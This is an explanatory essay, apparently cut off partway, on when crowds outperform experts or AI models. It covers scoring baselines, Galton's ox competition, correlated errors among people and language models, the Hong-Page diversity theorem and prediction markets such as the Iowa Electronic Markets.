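# When crowds of people have solved problems better than concentrated expertise, and whether they would against highly capable AI

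## What is being compared, and what counts as outperforming

In research on collective problem-solving, a crowd is a large number of people, mostly not chosen for proven skill, whose contributions are combined into one result. The contributions may be guesses, votes, bets, steps of a proof or reports of software bugs. The rule for combining them, such as an average, a majority vote or a market price, is called the aggregation. The idea of using crowds is old, but the internet made them easier to assemble, and since the late 1990s organisers have used them for chess, mathematics, biochemistry, forecasting and computer security. Some of these efforts worked very well, but a great many produced nothing.

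In 1999 the world chess champion, Garry Kasparov, played a game over the internet against anyone who wanted to vote on the replies to his moves. Microsoft (1999), which hosted the game, counted more than 58,000 voters. Kasparov won after four months. Partway through, he rated the crowd's play at the level of a grandmaster, the highest title in chess (Microsoft, *Garry Kasparov Calls MSN World Challenge “One for the History Books”*, 1999). Ordinary groups look much less impressive. In *The Task Space*, Hu and colleagues (2026) gave 20 laboratory tasks to 1,231 people, who worked alone or in groups of three or six. The groups beat a randomly picked individual in 93% of the experimental conditions, but the best individual in only 26%. It seems odd that thousands of strangers could challenge the world champion when small groups usually don't beat their own best member.

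Some of the oddness goes away once the comparisons are spelled out. Nobody showed that the chess crowd played better than the best player in it, and it did lose. The committees faced a harder test than "did surprisingly well". (They were also tiny, and their tasks were short, so the 26% says little directly about a crowd of thousands working for months.)

The alternative to a crowd is concentrated expertise, which means one expert (such as a world champion), a small team of experts (such as a research group) or one computer program (such as a chess program or a current AI model). People sometimes call this a "single expert system", but the term can be misleading because in the 1980s an "expert system" was a particular kind of program that applied hand-written if-then rules.

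### Four baselines

A claim that a group did better has to specify what it did better than. Hill (1982) reviewed experiments on groups and individuals and distinguished four comparisons: a group against an individual, against the most competent of several individuals, against the pooled answers of people who had not worked together, and against a mathematical model of what the group should achieve. For internet crowds, a slightly different set is more useful because so many of the claims are about outsiders and machines. A crowd may beat its average member, its best member, the best outside expert or the best machine.

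In an invented example, five hikers guess the height of a 30-metre tree. Their guesses are 22, 25, 32, 38 and 48 metres, which average 33, so the crowd is off by 3 metres. A forester estimates 31 metres, and a laser rangefinder measures 30.1.

| Rival | Its error | The crowd, with an error of 3 metres |
|---|---|---|
| Average hiker | 8.2 metres | wins easily |
| Best hiker | 2 metres | loses narrowly |
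| Forester | 1 metre | loses |
| Rangefinder | 0.1 metres | loses badly |

The crowd's error was less than half the typical person's, but thirty times that of a handheld instrument.

The average member is the easiest of these rivals to beat. Researchers call doing so weak synergy, and for averaged guesses it is no achievement, because arithmetic guarantees that the average guess is at least as close as the typical guesser. Beating the best member is strong synergy, a definition that the review *Collective intelligence in teams* also uses. This is much more interesting, but how hard it is depends on how the best member is picked. Nobody knew before measuring the tree that the hiker who said 32 would come closest, and someone else might come closest at the next tree. A best member chosen after the results are in has some luck as well as skill. Hu and colleagues compared their groups with the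 best performer on the task itself, so their 26% comes from a fairly harsh test. Someone deciding in advance whether to ask the group or one person can only pick that person by track record, and groups would probably look better against that choice.

*Multi-Agent Teams Hold Experts Back* (Pappu, El and colleagues, 2026) studied teams of different AI models that discussed a question and then voted. The teams fell 6.3% to 41.1% short of their best member. The paper also calculated the score a team would reach if it always went with whichever member was right on that particular question. Weaker models sometimes got answers that stronger ones missed, so this ceiling can be a higher bar than the best member's score. It is a good measure of the group's combined knowledge, but it can overstate what anyone could have got by asking one expert.

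The outside expert raises a different problem, because the result depends on which expert is chosen. A crowd may beat the specialist an organisation happened to employ and still do worse than the best person in the field. The machine baseline also changes over time. *AIA Forecaster* (2025) describes an AI forecasting system whose accuracy was indistinguishable from that of superforecasters, people selected for top accuracy in forecasting tournaments. A crowd's victory over the best program therefore needs a date, since it is good evidence only about the programs available at the time.

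### How results are scored

Games give a win or a loss, which is clear but coarse. A crowd that resigns at move 62 against the world champion gets the same score, zero, as one that blunders its queen at move 8. One game is also only one observation, however many people took part.

The natural score for an estimate is its distance from the truth, as with the tree. Rankings can be scored the same way. In the Moon Survival exercise, a standard task in group psychology, people rank 15 items by their usefulness after a crash landing on the moon, and researchers add up how many places each item sits from its position in NASA's ranking. Because the experts' ranking is treated as the truth, their error is always zero, so a task scored this way can never show a crowd beating the best outside expert.

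What is measured can matter as much as whom the group is compared with. Hu and colleagues found that groups solving a puzzle about assigning students to rooms scored higher than the typical individual but not the best one. An earlier experiment by Almaatouq and colleagues used the same kind of puzzle and looked at efficiency. According to their Computational Social Science Lab, teams were more efficient than even the most efficient individuals when the puzzle was complex, but not when it was simple. The puzzles and participants also differed between the two experiments, so the choice of measure may not fully explain the different results.

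Forecasts come as probabilities, and the usual way to grade them is the Brier score, the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome:

$$\text{Brier score} = (p - o)^2$$

Here $p$ is the forecast and $o$ is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. A forecast of 70% scores $(0.7 - 1)^2 = 0.09$ if the event happens and $(0.7 - 0)^2 = 0.49$ if it doesn't. A forecaster's overall score is the mean across many questions. Someone who answers 50% to every question scores 0.25, which makes 0.25 a useful baseline for a forecaster who knows nothing.

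The squaring is there for a reason. The meteorologist Glenn Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, wanted a score that weather forecasters couldn't improve by writing down something other than what they believed. Take a forecaster who really believes 70%. If that belief is right, reporting it gives an expected score of $0.7 \times 0.09 + 0.3 \times 0.49 = 0.21$. Exaggerating to 100% gives 0.30, and retreating to 50% gives 0.25. The honest number does best, and this holds for any belief, not just 70%. (Brier added up the squared errors for "rain" and for "no rain", so his scale ran from 0 to 2, and his figures are double the modern ones. Anyone comparing scores across papers has to check which scale they are on.)

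A low Brier score alone does not show skill, as *Can LLMs Predict the Future?* (2026) points out. If an event happens 2% of the time, someone who always forecasts 2% will average about 0.02 without knowing anything about the individual cases. One remedy is to compare a forecaster with someone who knows only how often the event occurs. Brier did this with ten rain forecasts, which scored about 0.10 on the modern scale. It rained on 30% of the days, so forecasting 30% every day would have scored 0.21.

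Another remedy is to have all the forecasters answer the same questions. When that isn't possible, one can adjust the scores for difficulty, because otherwise a crowd that picks easy questions will look more accurate than an expert who takes hard ones. *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* (2026) reports that ForecastBench, a public leaderboard for forecasters, subtracts an estimate of the question's difficulty from the Brier score and adds back the average difficulty. A score of 0.20 on a question with difficulty 0.30, where the average difficulty is 0.15, becomes 0.05.

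Last, some problems are either solved or not, as when the task is to find a valid proof. This is about as objective as scoring gets, but it ignores effort. A solution found on the first try counts the same as one found after ten thousand failed attempts.

### What else could explain a win

Suppose a crowd does beat a strong rival on a fair score. It still doesn't follow that being a crowd was what helped.

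The simplest alternative explanation for a crowd's success is that it put in more work. If 10,000 volunteers each give an hour, they have put in around five working years, so they should be compared with an expert who has five years to work on the problem. Experimenters control for this with "nominal groups", which are random sets of three or six people who worked alone. They compare each real group with a set of the same size, so that only the interaction differs. But the comparison has to be with the set's combined output. When Hu and colleagues had groups invent categories for foods, the groups came up with 1.6 times as many ideas as the best person in the matching set. Even the smaller groups had three people, though, so simply combining three separate lists might have done better.

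A fair comparison also has to match time and tools. The voters in the 1999 game had a day for each move, far longer than a player normally gets at the board. *The Kasparov-World Match* (Marko and Haworth, 1999) describes the chess software and endgame databases the voters used. They should be compared with an expert who has the same day and the same software, but that comparison is rarely available.

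Crowds often seem to include experts. Marko and Haworth also report that four young coaches recommended moves to the voters and that a core of 10 to 20 regular analysts emerged on the game's bulletin board. Brabham, in *The Myth of Amateur Crowds*, notes that nearly 70% of the solvers at InnoCentive, a company that puts research problems out to the public, held science PhDs. When a problem goes out to thousands of people and one specialist answers it, the crowd has worked as a way of finding the specialist. That can be very valuable, but it isn't evidence that many ordinary people together know more than an expert.

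The last confound is that some cases get far more publicity than others. Newspapers cover a crowd that takes on a world champion, but not an empty suggestion box. Piezunka and Dahlander studied nearly 24,000 attempts by organisations to collect ideas from outsiders, and the median one drew fewer than one idea a month, according to STVP, Stanford's entrepreneurship centre. INSEAD Knowledge reports that even organisations at the 90th percentile got fewer than 30 suggestions in a year. Suggestion schemes are not research projects, so these numbers aren't a failure rate for crowds in general, but they do show how unrepresentative a handful of celebrated successes may be. Hu made a related complaint to Knowledge at Wharton: "All too often, we draw broad lessons from individual case studies".

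### Features of the task

In Hu and colleagues' study, groups did anywhere from three times worse than the best individual to 60% better, depending on the task. This variation was partly predictable from the tasks' features. The researchers described each task by 24 features, fitted a model on 15 tasks and tested it on the other five, where it predicted the groups' advantage better than an older scheme that sorts tasks into types. So it makes sense to ask which features of a problem favour a crowd, and five come up repeatedly.

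Independent errors are unrelated mistakes, so one person's overestimate can cancel another's underestimate. People who copy each other, or who all read the same wrong article, err in the same direction, so adding more of them doesn't help.

Information is dispersed when different people hold different relevant pieces of it. The psychologist Norman Maier observed that a group has more information than any of its members, even when one member knows far more than the rest.

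Modularity is the degree to which a task splits into parts that people can work on separately. Transcribing an archive is much more modular than plotting a novel.

Verification means checking whether a proposed solution is good. It is easy when checking a solution takes much less effort than finding one, as with an anagram. When verification is easy, a crowd can accept help from people nobody has reason to trust.

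The fifth feature is uncertainty about which approach will work. If no one can tell in advance which of twenty methods will work, twenty people trying one each have an advantage over an expert who can only follow a few. But in experiments by Hu and colleagues, groups tended to do worse when people were unsure whether a solution was any good, so trying many approaches helps mainly when somebody can tell which succeeded.

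## Averaging independent judgements

The simplest way to combine people's judgements is to average them. Nobody has to confer or check anyone else's work, so any advantage must come from the way individual errors combine. The standard example is a competition at a livestock show in Plymouth, which the statistician Francis Galton described in 1907. Visitors paid sixpence to guess the dressed weight of an ox, which is the weight of its carcass after butchering. Galton borrowed the entry cards, 787 of which were usable.

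He also made some copying errors, which *Revisiting Francis Galton's Forecasting Competition* (Wallis, 2014) corrected from Galton's own papers. The ox weighed 1,197 pounds, exactly the mean of the guesses. The median (the middle guess, which Galton preferred) was 1,208 pounds. Individual guesses were much worse, with about half below 1,162 or above 1,236 pounds.

Galton's result is sometimes exaggerated. *Improving Collective Estimations Using Resistance to Social Influence* credits him with finding that the median beat every individual guess, but one competitor guessed exactly 1,197, which was as accurate as the mean and more accurate than the median. It's also unclear how ordinary this crowd was. In *Not a Vox Populi, but a Vox Expertorum*, a letter replying to Galton, Perry-Coste (1907) suspected that the great majority of entrants in such competitions were butchers, farmers or others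 who worked with cattle. He had no count, but if he was right, several hundred of the guesses Galton averaged came from semi-professionals.

### Why errors cancel

Suppose the truth is 100 and three people guess 70, 90 and 125. Their average is 95.

| Guess | Squared distance from the truth (100) | Squared distance from the average (95) |
|---|---|---|
| 70 | 900 | 625 |
| 90 | 100 | 25 |
| 125 | 625 | 900 |
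| Mean | 541.7 | 516.7 |

The crowd is off by 5, so its squared error is 25, which is also 541.7 − 516.7. This is no coincidence. For any set of guesses $s_1, \dots, s_n$ with average $c$ and true value $\theta$:

$$(c-\theta)^2 = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(s_i-\theta)^2 - \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(s_i-c)^2$$

The crowd's squared error equals the average individual squared error minus the spread of the guesses. The proof splits each person's error into two parts, the difference between their guess and the average guess, and the difference between the average guess and the truth. Squaring the sum gives the two squares plus a cross term. The cross terms add up to zero across the crowd because the differences above the average cancel those below it. Romaniega (2023) points out in *Fatal Errors and Misuse of Mathematics in the Hong-Page Theorem* that this is a version of Pythagoras' theorem.

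The spread of the guesses for Galton's ox was about 3,830, the square of their standard deviation of 61.9 pounds. The mean guess had no error, so the average squared error of the individual guesses was also about 3,830, and averaging cancelled all of it.

The spread can't be negative, so the crowd's squared error never exceeds the average member's. But this doesn't guarantee that the crowd beats most of its members. If the truth is 100 and four people say 100 while a fifth says 200, the average is 120, which is worse than four of the five guesses. How often the crowd beats most people therefore has to be measured. *Studying the "Wisdom of Crowds" at Scale* compared crowd answers (a median or the most popular choice) with individual ones across many topics. The crowd ranked around the 65th percentile on average. It did at least slightly better than average on every question, while even the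 best individuals sometimes did badly.

More diversity does not necessarily mean less error, because changing a guess changes both terms on the right of the identity. If the person who guessed 125 had said 170, the spread would have more than tripled, but the crowd's error would have doubled from 5 to 10. People often misread the identity on this point. Romaniega criticises the economist Scott Page for doing so in a lecture, though he adds that Page gets it right elsewhere.

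### How many people it takes to match an expert

The identity describes one set of guesses after the fact. To decide in advance whether to ask a crowd or an expert, one needs to know how large the crowd's error will typically be. Suppose each of $n$ people makes errors that average out to zero over many questions, with standard deviation $s$, and that any two people's errors have correlation $r$. The variance of their average, which is also its expected squared error, is:

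$$s^2\left[r + \frac{1-r}{n}\right]$$

With independent errors, $r = 0$ and the variance is $s^2/n$, so it shrinks towards zero as people join. With correlated errors, only the second part shrinks, so the variance never falls below $rs^2$, however large the crowd.

Suppose an expert's errors also average out to zero, with a standard deviation of 8, and each crowd member's errors have a standard deviation of 20. The expert's variance is 64 and each crowd member's is 400.

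| Correlation between errors | Standard deviation of an unlimited crowd | People needed to beat the expert |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 7 |
| 0.1 | 6.3 | 16 |
| 0.15 | 7.7 | 86 |
| 0.3 | 11.0 | no number is enough |

At a correlation of 0.1, for example, the average of 15 people has a variance of 40 + 360/15 = 64, the same as the expert's, and adding a sixteenth person brings it below the expert's. A big enough crowd beats this expert whenever the correlation is below 0.16, but no crowd, however large, does at higher correlations. So a small change in how much people's errors overlap can matter more than a huge change in how many people take part.

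Shared bias is a separate problem. If everyone tends to guess too high by an amount $b$, averaging leaves that error untouched and adds $b^2$ to the expected squared error. With otherwise independent errors, a shared bias of 5 raises the number needed from 7 to 11. A bias of 10 contributes 100 on its own, which already exceeds the expert's 64, so no crowd is large enough. (If the bias is the same every time, someone with a record of past guesses can subtract it. Correlated errors that change direction from question to question are harder to fix.)

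If the 787 guesses in Galton's data were independent and unbiased, their mean would typically miss by only about 2 pounds, so a near-perfect answer would be expected. It is more remarkable that hundreds of people had so little shared bias. Averaging does not explain this, but their experience with cattle might.

### What happens when people see each other's guesses

Letting people copy each other is the easiest way to make their errors overlap. In *How Social Influence Can Undermine the Wisdom of Crowd Effect* (Lorenz, Rauhut and colleagues, 2011), people answered factual questions over several rounds, and some saw what others had guessed. Their guesses moved closer together, but the collective answer didn't become more accurate. An organiser could easily mistake the growing agreement for growing accuracy.

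Other experiments seem to conflict with this. *Modelling Influence and Opinion Evolution in Online Collective Behaviour* reports that when groups of six estimated proportions over three rounds, the median individual error fell from 11.9 to 10.0 to 9.8 on a 100-point scale. The identity shows how both results can hold. If the people who guessed 70, 90 and 125 each move halfway towards the average of 95, their guesses become 82.5, 92.5 and 110. The average individual squared error drops from 541.7 to 154.2, but the crowd is no more accurate because its average is still 95.

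Social influence does sometimes move the average, for better or worse. Almaatouq, Rahimian and colleagues (2022), in *The distribution of initial estimates moderates the effect of social influence*, reanalysed four experiments with 2,885 people and found that whether influence helped depended jointly on how the initial guesses were distributed and how centralised the network was. Discussion may also do more than let people copy each other's guesses, since they can hear reasons. Navajas and colleagues (2018) found that averaging the conclusions of a few small debates was more accurate than averaging the guesses of a large crowd. Stafford, in *How to outsmart a crowd of 5000 people in 4 minutes*, finds the result compelling, but notes that groups of five had only a minute to talk and would like another team to replicate it. A rule against ever letting the crowd talk is probably too strong,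 but collecting everyone's first guess beforehand takes little effort and keeps the independent average available.

### Fewer, better judges

If some people are known to be better than others, averaging everyone's judgements wastes that knowledge. Picking the single best person relies too much on past record, which is partly luck. As a compromise, Mannes, Soll and Larrick proposed averaging the judgements of three to six well-chosen experts in *The Wisdom of Small Crowds* (2012). They tested the idea with simulations and 90 existing data sets in *The wisdom of select crowds* (2014), and averaging five knowledgeable judges did well across a wide range of conditions.

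The variance formula suggests why so few people are enough. Going from one person to an unlimited crowd reduces the variance by $(1-r)s^2$, and five people achieve 80% of that reduction, whatever the correlation. After the first handful, finding people with smaller errors usually helps more than finding more people.

The select-crowd method needs some way to rank the judges. Soll says in Duke Fuqua's *Are Crowds Wiser Than Individuals?* that it is meant for cases with perhaps 30, 40 or 100 people to choose from. A select crowd's success is also hard to count as a victory for crowds over expertise, because five people picked for their skill are a small expert team that doesn't need to meet.

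### Does diversity beat ability?

A much stronger claim is that choosing people at random is sometimes better than choosing the best performers. In *Groups of diverse problem solvers can outperform groups of high-ability problem solvers*, Hong and Page (2004) supported this claim with a simulation and a theorem, which they summed up as "diversity trumps ability".

The "problem solvers" in the simulation are simple search routines called agents. They search for a high point on a ring of 2,000 points, each with a random height between 0 and 100. Each agent has three step lengths between 1 and 12. An agent with steps of 1, 4 and 11 checks the point one place ahead and moves there if it is higher, then does the same with 4 and 11, and repeats this until none of its steps leads to a higher point. The agents in a group take turns, each starting where the last one got stuck. Over 50 trials, groups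 of ten randomly chosen agents reached an average height of 94.53, compared with 92.56 for groups of the ten best individual agents. The best agents tended to have similar steps, so they got stuck in the same places.

Two features of this setup limit how far its results apply to crowds of people. First, the agents barely differed in ability. In one typical run, the best scored 87.3 alone and the worst 84.3. Second, the agents didn't average their answers. Each could see immediately whether a new point was higher, so bad suggestions did no harm. The setup therefore resembles a problem whose solutions are easy to check much more than it resembles guessing the weight of an ox.

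The theorem makes similar assumptions:

- No agent ever makes a solution worse.
- No agent always finds the best solution.
- Wherever the search gets stuck short of the best solution, at least one agent can improve on it.
- One agent is better on average than all the others.

Under these conditions and at some group sizes, randomly drawn agents will outperform the same number of top agents from a larger random draw.

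The mathematician Abigail Thompson showed in *Does Diversity Trump Ability?* (2014) that the theorem is false as stated, because it also needs the assumption that no two solutions have equal value. She argued that with this assumption added, the theorem is trivial. Suppose there are six kinds of agent, and each throw of a die picks one. Fifty throws will almost certainly include all six kinds, which by assumption always find the best solution together. If the die is instead thrown 10,000 times and only the best fifty agents are kept, they will almost certainly all be copies of the same top agent. Copies get stuck in the same place, so they do no better than one. The first group wins only because it contains every kind of agent and the second contains copies of just one. An employer choosing among real applicants would not end up with a group of identical people.

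Page replied in a comment that The College Fix printed with its article *Mathematicians refute oft-cited 'diversity trumps ability' study*. He called the missing assumption a technicality because ties have zero probability when values are random. He wrote that the theorem was meant to show that the result was possible, and that the simulation suggested it held more widely. The title of his reply, "Ability Can Trump Diversity (It also may not)", is a much weaker claim than the slogan "diversity trumps ability".

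Thompson also argued that the simulation showed the benefits of randomness, but she seems to have been wrong. Her evidence was that groups she built to be as diverse as possible, by Hong and Page's own measure, did worse than the median random group. That measure treats steps of (5, 6, 9) and (9, 5, 6) as completely different, although they are the same three steps in another order. In *Diversity, Ability, and Expertise in Epistemic Communities*, Grim, Singer and colleagues (2019) instead built groups that covered as many different step lengths as possible, and these beat the random groups. Grim and Singer's team also replicated Hong and Page's original result, with random agents winning on 97.6% of 1,000 landscapes.

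The same paper found a more serious problem. On a purely random landscape, an agent's success does not predict how it will do on the next one, so the "best" agents were merely lucky. When Grim and colleagues made neighbouring heights similar, so that skill carried over between problems, groups of the best agents narrowly beat random groups. Allowing a wider range of step lengths shifted the result back towards random groups. *Modeling cognitive diversity in group problem solving* (Reijula and Kuorikoski, 2022) found that in nearly half of the cases the ten random agents had all twelve possible steps between them, so the group could try every step.

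The theorem is therefore poor evidence for preferring random people to experts. Still, the top scorers on a test may be good in the same way, in which case a second one adds little to the first.

### Crowds of language models

Averaging forecasts can also work with language models. *Wisdom of the Silicon Crowd* (Schoenegger, Tuminauskaite and colleagues, 2024) combined forecasts from twelve models on 31 yes-or-no questions from a forecasting tournament. The combined forecasts were statistically indistinguishable in accuracy from the aggregate of 925 human forecasters. With only 31 questions, the study could have missed a moderate difference, and AI forecasters have improved a lot since then. The models also shared a bias, with forecasts averaging above 50% even though only about half of the events happened. Adding more models with the same bias wouldn't remove it.

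Tests on older questions can further overstate how well a group of models performs, because the models may all have seen the answers in training. *Wisdom of LLM Crowds* (2026) covers both this problem, known as contamination, and aggregation.

Models from different companies make many of the same mistakes. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) measured how often two models chose the same wrong answer when both got a multiple-choice question wrong. Across 71 models on the HELM leaderboard, this happened 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had chosen randomly among the wrong answers. Across 349 models on a Hugging Face leaderboard, the figures were 42% and 13%. Models from the same company agreed more often, as did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies and had different architectures.

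These percentages aren't values of $r$, so they can't go straight into the formula. Random choice is also a low baseline, because some wrong answers are more tempting than others and would attract people too. Kim and colleagues cite a more direct comparison by Wenger and Kenett (2025), who found that models' responses to creative tasks resembled each other much more than people's did.

In extreme cases a vote is useless. Of more than 12,000 questions in a benchmark called MMLU-Pro, *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024) found 160 that all 37 tested models got wrong. On one of them all 37 chose the same wrong answer, and on six more 36 of them did. (Some of these could be mistakes in the answer key.)

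Copies of one model should share even more errors than different models do. Their answers can differ because the software picks words partly at random, and averaging removes that randomness. But the copies have the same training, so if one misinterprets a question, the others mostly will too. Kim and colleagues cite Wu and colleagues (2024), who found that changing the prompt or the amount of randomness didn't fix the lack of variety in a model's answers.

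Averaging helps less when errors are correlated. As an invented example, suppose a model's errors have a standard deviation of 20 and the errors of its copies correlate at 0.9. Averaging an unlimited number of copies reduces the standard deviation only to 19. Averaging five different models, equally accurate but with errors correlated at 0.5, reduces it to 15.5. People's errors may well correlate less than that because they have different experiences and sources, though people who read the same news won't be independent either.

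Even a human crowd with low correlation can be less accurate than a single model. If the model has a standard deviation of 8, like the expert in the earlier example, a crowd whose members' errors have a correlation of 0.3 can't match it at any size, because even an unlimited crowd has a standard deviation of 11. But the crowd can still improve the model's estimate. If the crowd's errors are unrelated to the model's, a simple average of the two has a standard deviation of 6.8, better than either alone. The average beats the model as long as the correlation between the crowd's errors and the model's is below about 0.4. Schoenegger and colleagues saw a hint of this with GPT-4 and Claude 2. Showing the models the human median improved their forecasts, but simply averaging the human and machine forecasts worked better.

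## Weighting opinions by money: prediction markets

An average counts every guess equally, even guesses from people who know nothing about the question. In a prediction market, people choose how much their opinion counts by how much money they bet on it. They trade contracts that pay out if an event happens, and the price serves as the group's forecast.

A typical contract pays a dollar if a certain candidate wins an election and nothing otherwise. If it costs 60 cents, someone who puts the chance at 70% expects to gain 10 cents by buying, and someone who puts it at 50% expects to gain 10 cents by selling. Buying pushes the price up and selling pushes it down, until few people think they can profit by trading further. Traders therefore read a price of 60 cents as a probability of about 60%.

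Traders in a prediction market earn the most from knowledge that other traders lack, and people with nothing to add can stay out. If everyone knows that a candidate is ill, the price of a bet on that candidate has already fallen, and no one can profit from the news. Whoever learns of the illness first can sell at the old price, and these sales start moving the price to where it should be.

This means the traders needn't resemble the population. In the University of Iowa's 2000 presidential market, three quarters of the active traders were men and a fifth lived in Iowa (Berg, Nelson and Rietz, 2008, *Prediction Market Accuracy in the Long Run*). They would have been a poor sample for an opinion poll, but they were forecasting how other people would vote.

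### What the price measures

The price in a prediction market may not equal anyone's probability for the event. Manski (2004), in *Interpreting the Predictions of Prediction Markets*, considered traders who care only about their expected winnings, and so stake all their money whenever the price differs from their belief. Suppose each trader has 100 dollars, and a contract that pays a dollar if the event happens is priced at a third of a dollar. A buyer can buy 300 contracts, but a seller can sell only 150, because each one could lose two thirds of a dollar. Supply therefore matches demand only if there are twice as many sellers as buyers. The price then shows that a third of the traders think the event is more likely than 33%, but not how far anyone's belief is from the price. The average belief of all the traders could be anywhere from 11% to 56%.

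Most people don't bet everything on a small disagreement. Wolfers and Zitzewitz (2006), in *Interpreting Prediction Market Prices as Probabilities*, replied with a model in which an extra dollar matters less to people the richer they are. In the simplest version, a trader with wealth $y_j$ who believes the probability is $q_j$ buys this many contracts at price $\pi$ (a negative number means selling):

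$$x_j = y_j\,\frac{q_j-\pi}{\pi(1-\pi)}$$

Purchases and sales balance when

$$\pi = \frac{\sum_j y_j q_j}{\sum_j y_j}$$

which is the average belief weighted by wealth. If two traders with 100 dollars each believe 40% and 60%, and a third with 200 dollars believes 80%, the price settles at 65 cents. An unweighted average would be 60%. Wolfers and Zitzewitz found that other common attitudes to risk usually moved the price by no more than about a percentage point when beliefs were moderately spread out, with the largest gaps near 0 and 1.

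Weighting by wealth improves a forecast if the people with more money in the market know more. That can happen over time, since accurate traders win money from inaccurate ones. But some people are rich for other reasons, and a newcomer with excellent information may have little to bet.

### A market that always quotes a price

Ordinary exchanges match buyers with sellers, so a well-informed trader may find nobody to trade with. A deeper problem, which Chen and Pennock (2010) explain in *Designing Markets for Prediction*, is that perfectly rational traders who only want to make money should refuse to trade with each other, because anyone willing to take the other side presumably knows something they don't. A sponsor who wants a forecast can solve both problems by paying for an automated market maker, a program that always offers to buy and sell.

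The economist Robin Hanson designed the best-known one. Hanson (2007), in *Logarithmic Market Scoring Rules for Modular Combinatorial Information Aggregation*, starts from a formula that pays one forecaster for accuracy, and lets anyone replace the current forecast by taking over the previous person's payment. The equivalent market has a contract for each possible outcome. If traders hold $q_i$ contracts on outcome $i$, the total they have paid is given by a cost function $C$, and the price of a contract on outcome $i$ is $p_i$:

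$$C(q)=b\ln\sum_i e^{q_i/b}, \qquad p_i=\frac{e^{q_i/b}}{\sum_j e^{q_j/b}}$$

The sponsor picks $b$, which controls how much trading it takes to move the price. Suppose $b = 100$ and nobody has traded yet in a yes/no market. Both prices are 50 cents, and $C = 100\ln 2 = 69.3$. To raise "yes" to 60 cents, a trader must buy enough contracts that $e^{q/100} = 1.5$, which gives $q = 40.5$. The cost function rises to $100\ln 2.5 = 91.6$, so the trader pays the difference, 22.3 dollars. If the event happens, the contracts pay 40.5 dollars, for a profit of 18.2 dollars.

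If this trader really believes 60%, stopping at 60 cents is the best choice:

| Price at which the trader stops | Contracts bought | Cost in dollars | Expected profit in dollars |
|---|---|---|---|
| 55 cents | 20.1 | 10.5 | 1.50 |
| 60 cents | 40.5 | 22.3 | 2.01 |
| 70 cents | 84.7 | 51.1 | −0.24 |

Like the Brier score, the rule rewards an honest forecast, at least from someone who trades only once. Chen and Pennock note that someone who can trade again may gain by bluffing, which means moving the price the wrong way and later profiting from other people's mistakes.

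The sponsor's loss doesn't depend on how many people trade. If the event happens, the sponsor loses $b\ln(p_{\text{final}}/p_{\text{initial}})$, which *LOPMM* (2026) also uses. Moving the price from 50 to 80 cents then costs the sponsor 47 dollars, whether one trader does it or a hundred do it in small steps. The most the sponsor can lose in this example is 69.3 dollars. Choosing $b$ is awkward, though. With $b = 10$, about 2 dollars would move the price from 50 to 60 cents, while with a very large $b$, trades barely move the price.

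### Iowa's traders against the polls

The Iowa Electronic Markets, which the University of Iowa started in 1988, are the most studied test of prediction markets. In their vote-share market, a candidate's contract pays one cent for each percentage point of the vote the candidate wins, so a price of 52 cents is a forecast of 52% of the vote. Each trader can invest between $5 and $500.

Berg and colleagues compared these prices with 964 national polls from the five presidential elections between 1988 and 2004. For each poll, they took the market's closing price on the last day of interviewing, before traders could have seen the poll's result. The price was closer to the final two-party vote 74% of the time. It missed by 1.82 percentage points on average, compared with 3.37 for the polls. More than 100 days before the election, the market missed by an average of 2.65 points and the polls by 4.49.

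But a poll in May measures how people would vote in May, and early leads usually shrink. In *Are Political Markets Really Superior to Polls as Election Predictors?*, Erikson and Wlezien (2008) therefore adjusted each day's polls to forecast the final vote. They based the adjustment only on earlier elections, going back to 1952. Their method cut a lead by more than half about 200 days before the election and by about a fifth just before it.

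| Forecast for each day, 1988–2004 | Average error in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Latest polls, unadjusted | 4.46 |
| Iowa vote-share price | 2.41 |
| Latest polls, adjusted | 2.13 |
| Adjusted polls, averaged over a week | 1.7 |

The errors are larger than in Berg and colleagues' comparison partly because this comparison counts every day equally, while most polls come late in a campaign. Iowa also ran contracts on who would win the popular vote, and the adjusted polls were closer to the outcome than those contracts' prices on 87% of days.

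Five elections aren't many, and the market forecast vote shares more accurately in two of them. Berg and colleagues also had reasons for using raw polls. Researchers don't agree on how to adjust polls, and many questions have no history from which to work out an adjustment. That is a good argument for using a market to forecast sales of a new product, but a weaker one for presidential elections, where a competent analyst can draw on old polls. The traders did slightly worse than such an analyst on vote shares and much worse on winners.

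The traders may have added little because pollsters had already collected most of the useful information. Erikson and Wlezien (2012), in *Markets vs. polls as election predictors*, found that betting prices predicted presidential elections far better before opinion polls existed than afterwards. Elections and betting also changed in other ways, but the finding fits the idea that a market helps most when nobody else has gathered the relevant facts.

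### Markets inside companies

A company's employees often know facts that nobody has gathered. A salesperson may know that a big client is unhappy, and an engineer may know that a product is late. Both may have reasons to keep quiet, especially when managers use forecasts to set sales quotas.

Chen and Plott (2002), in *Information Aggregation Mechanisms*, ran twelve forecasts at Hewlett-Packard, mostly of product sales. They divided the possible sales into about ten ranges and created a contract for each. They picked traders from different parts of the business who seemed likely to know different things, and opened the markets at lunchtime and in the evening for a week. By Hanson's count, the markets beat the company's official forecasts six times out of eight. This is encouraging but weak evidence, since a fair coin would land heads at least six times in eight tosses about 14% of the time.

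*Corporate Prediction Markets* (Cowgill and Zitzewitz, 2013) used much more data, from Google, Ford and the materials company Koch Industries. At Ford, the market's forecasts of weekly car sales had a mean squared error 25% lower than the experts' official forecasts, which most of the traders couldn't see. With only six car models over 13 weeks, though, the difference fell short of the usual standard of statistical significance (p = 0.104). The markets at Google and Koch also beat in-house experts, but those experts made their forecasts when setting up the contracts and may have put less effort into forecasting than Ford's experts did.

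Google's market gave employees a way to deliver bad news. The company had failed for six quarters to hire an executive for a new project, and employees had bet heavily that it would keep failing. A senior executive joked at a company meeting, "I am shocked and outraged by the lack of brown-nosing at this company". Management then changed its plans and filled the post.

Only Google let all its employees trade. Ford restricted its markets to relevant departments, and Koch and Hewlett-Packard hand-picked their traders. So these results mostly show that a market can combine the knowledge of scattered insiders better than the usual company process. They are much weaker evidence of what a crowd of outsiders could do.

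### Betting on whether studies will replicate

When a market beats an official forecast, it's hard to tell whether the betting helped or whether asking more people would have been enough. Replication projects, which repeat published experiments to check their results, allow a cleaner comparison because scientists both give their probabilities in a survey and trade on the outcomes.

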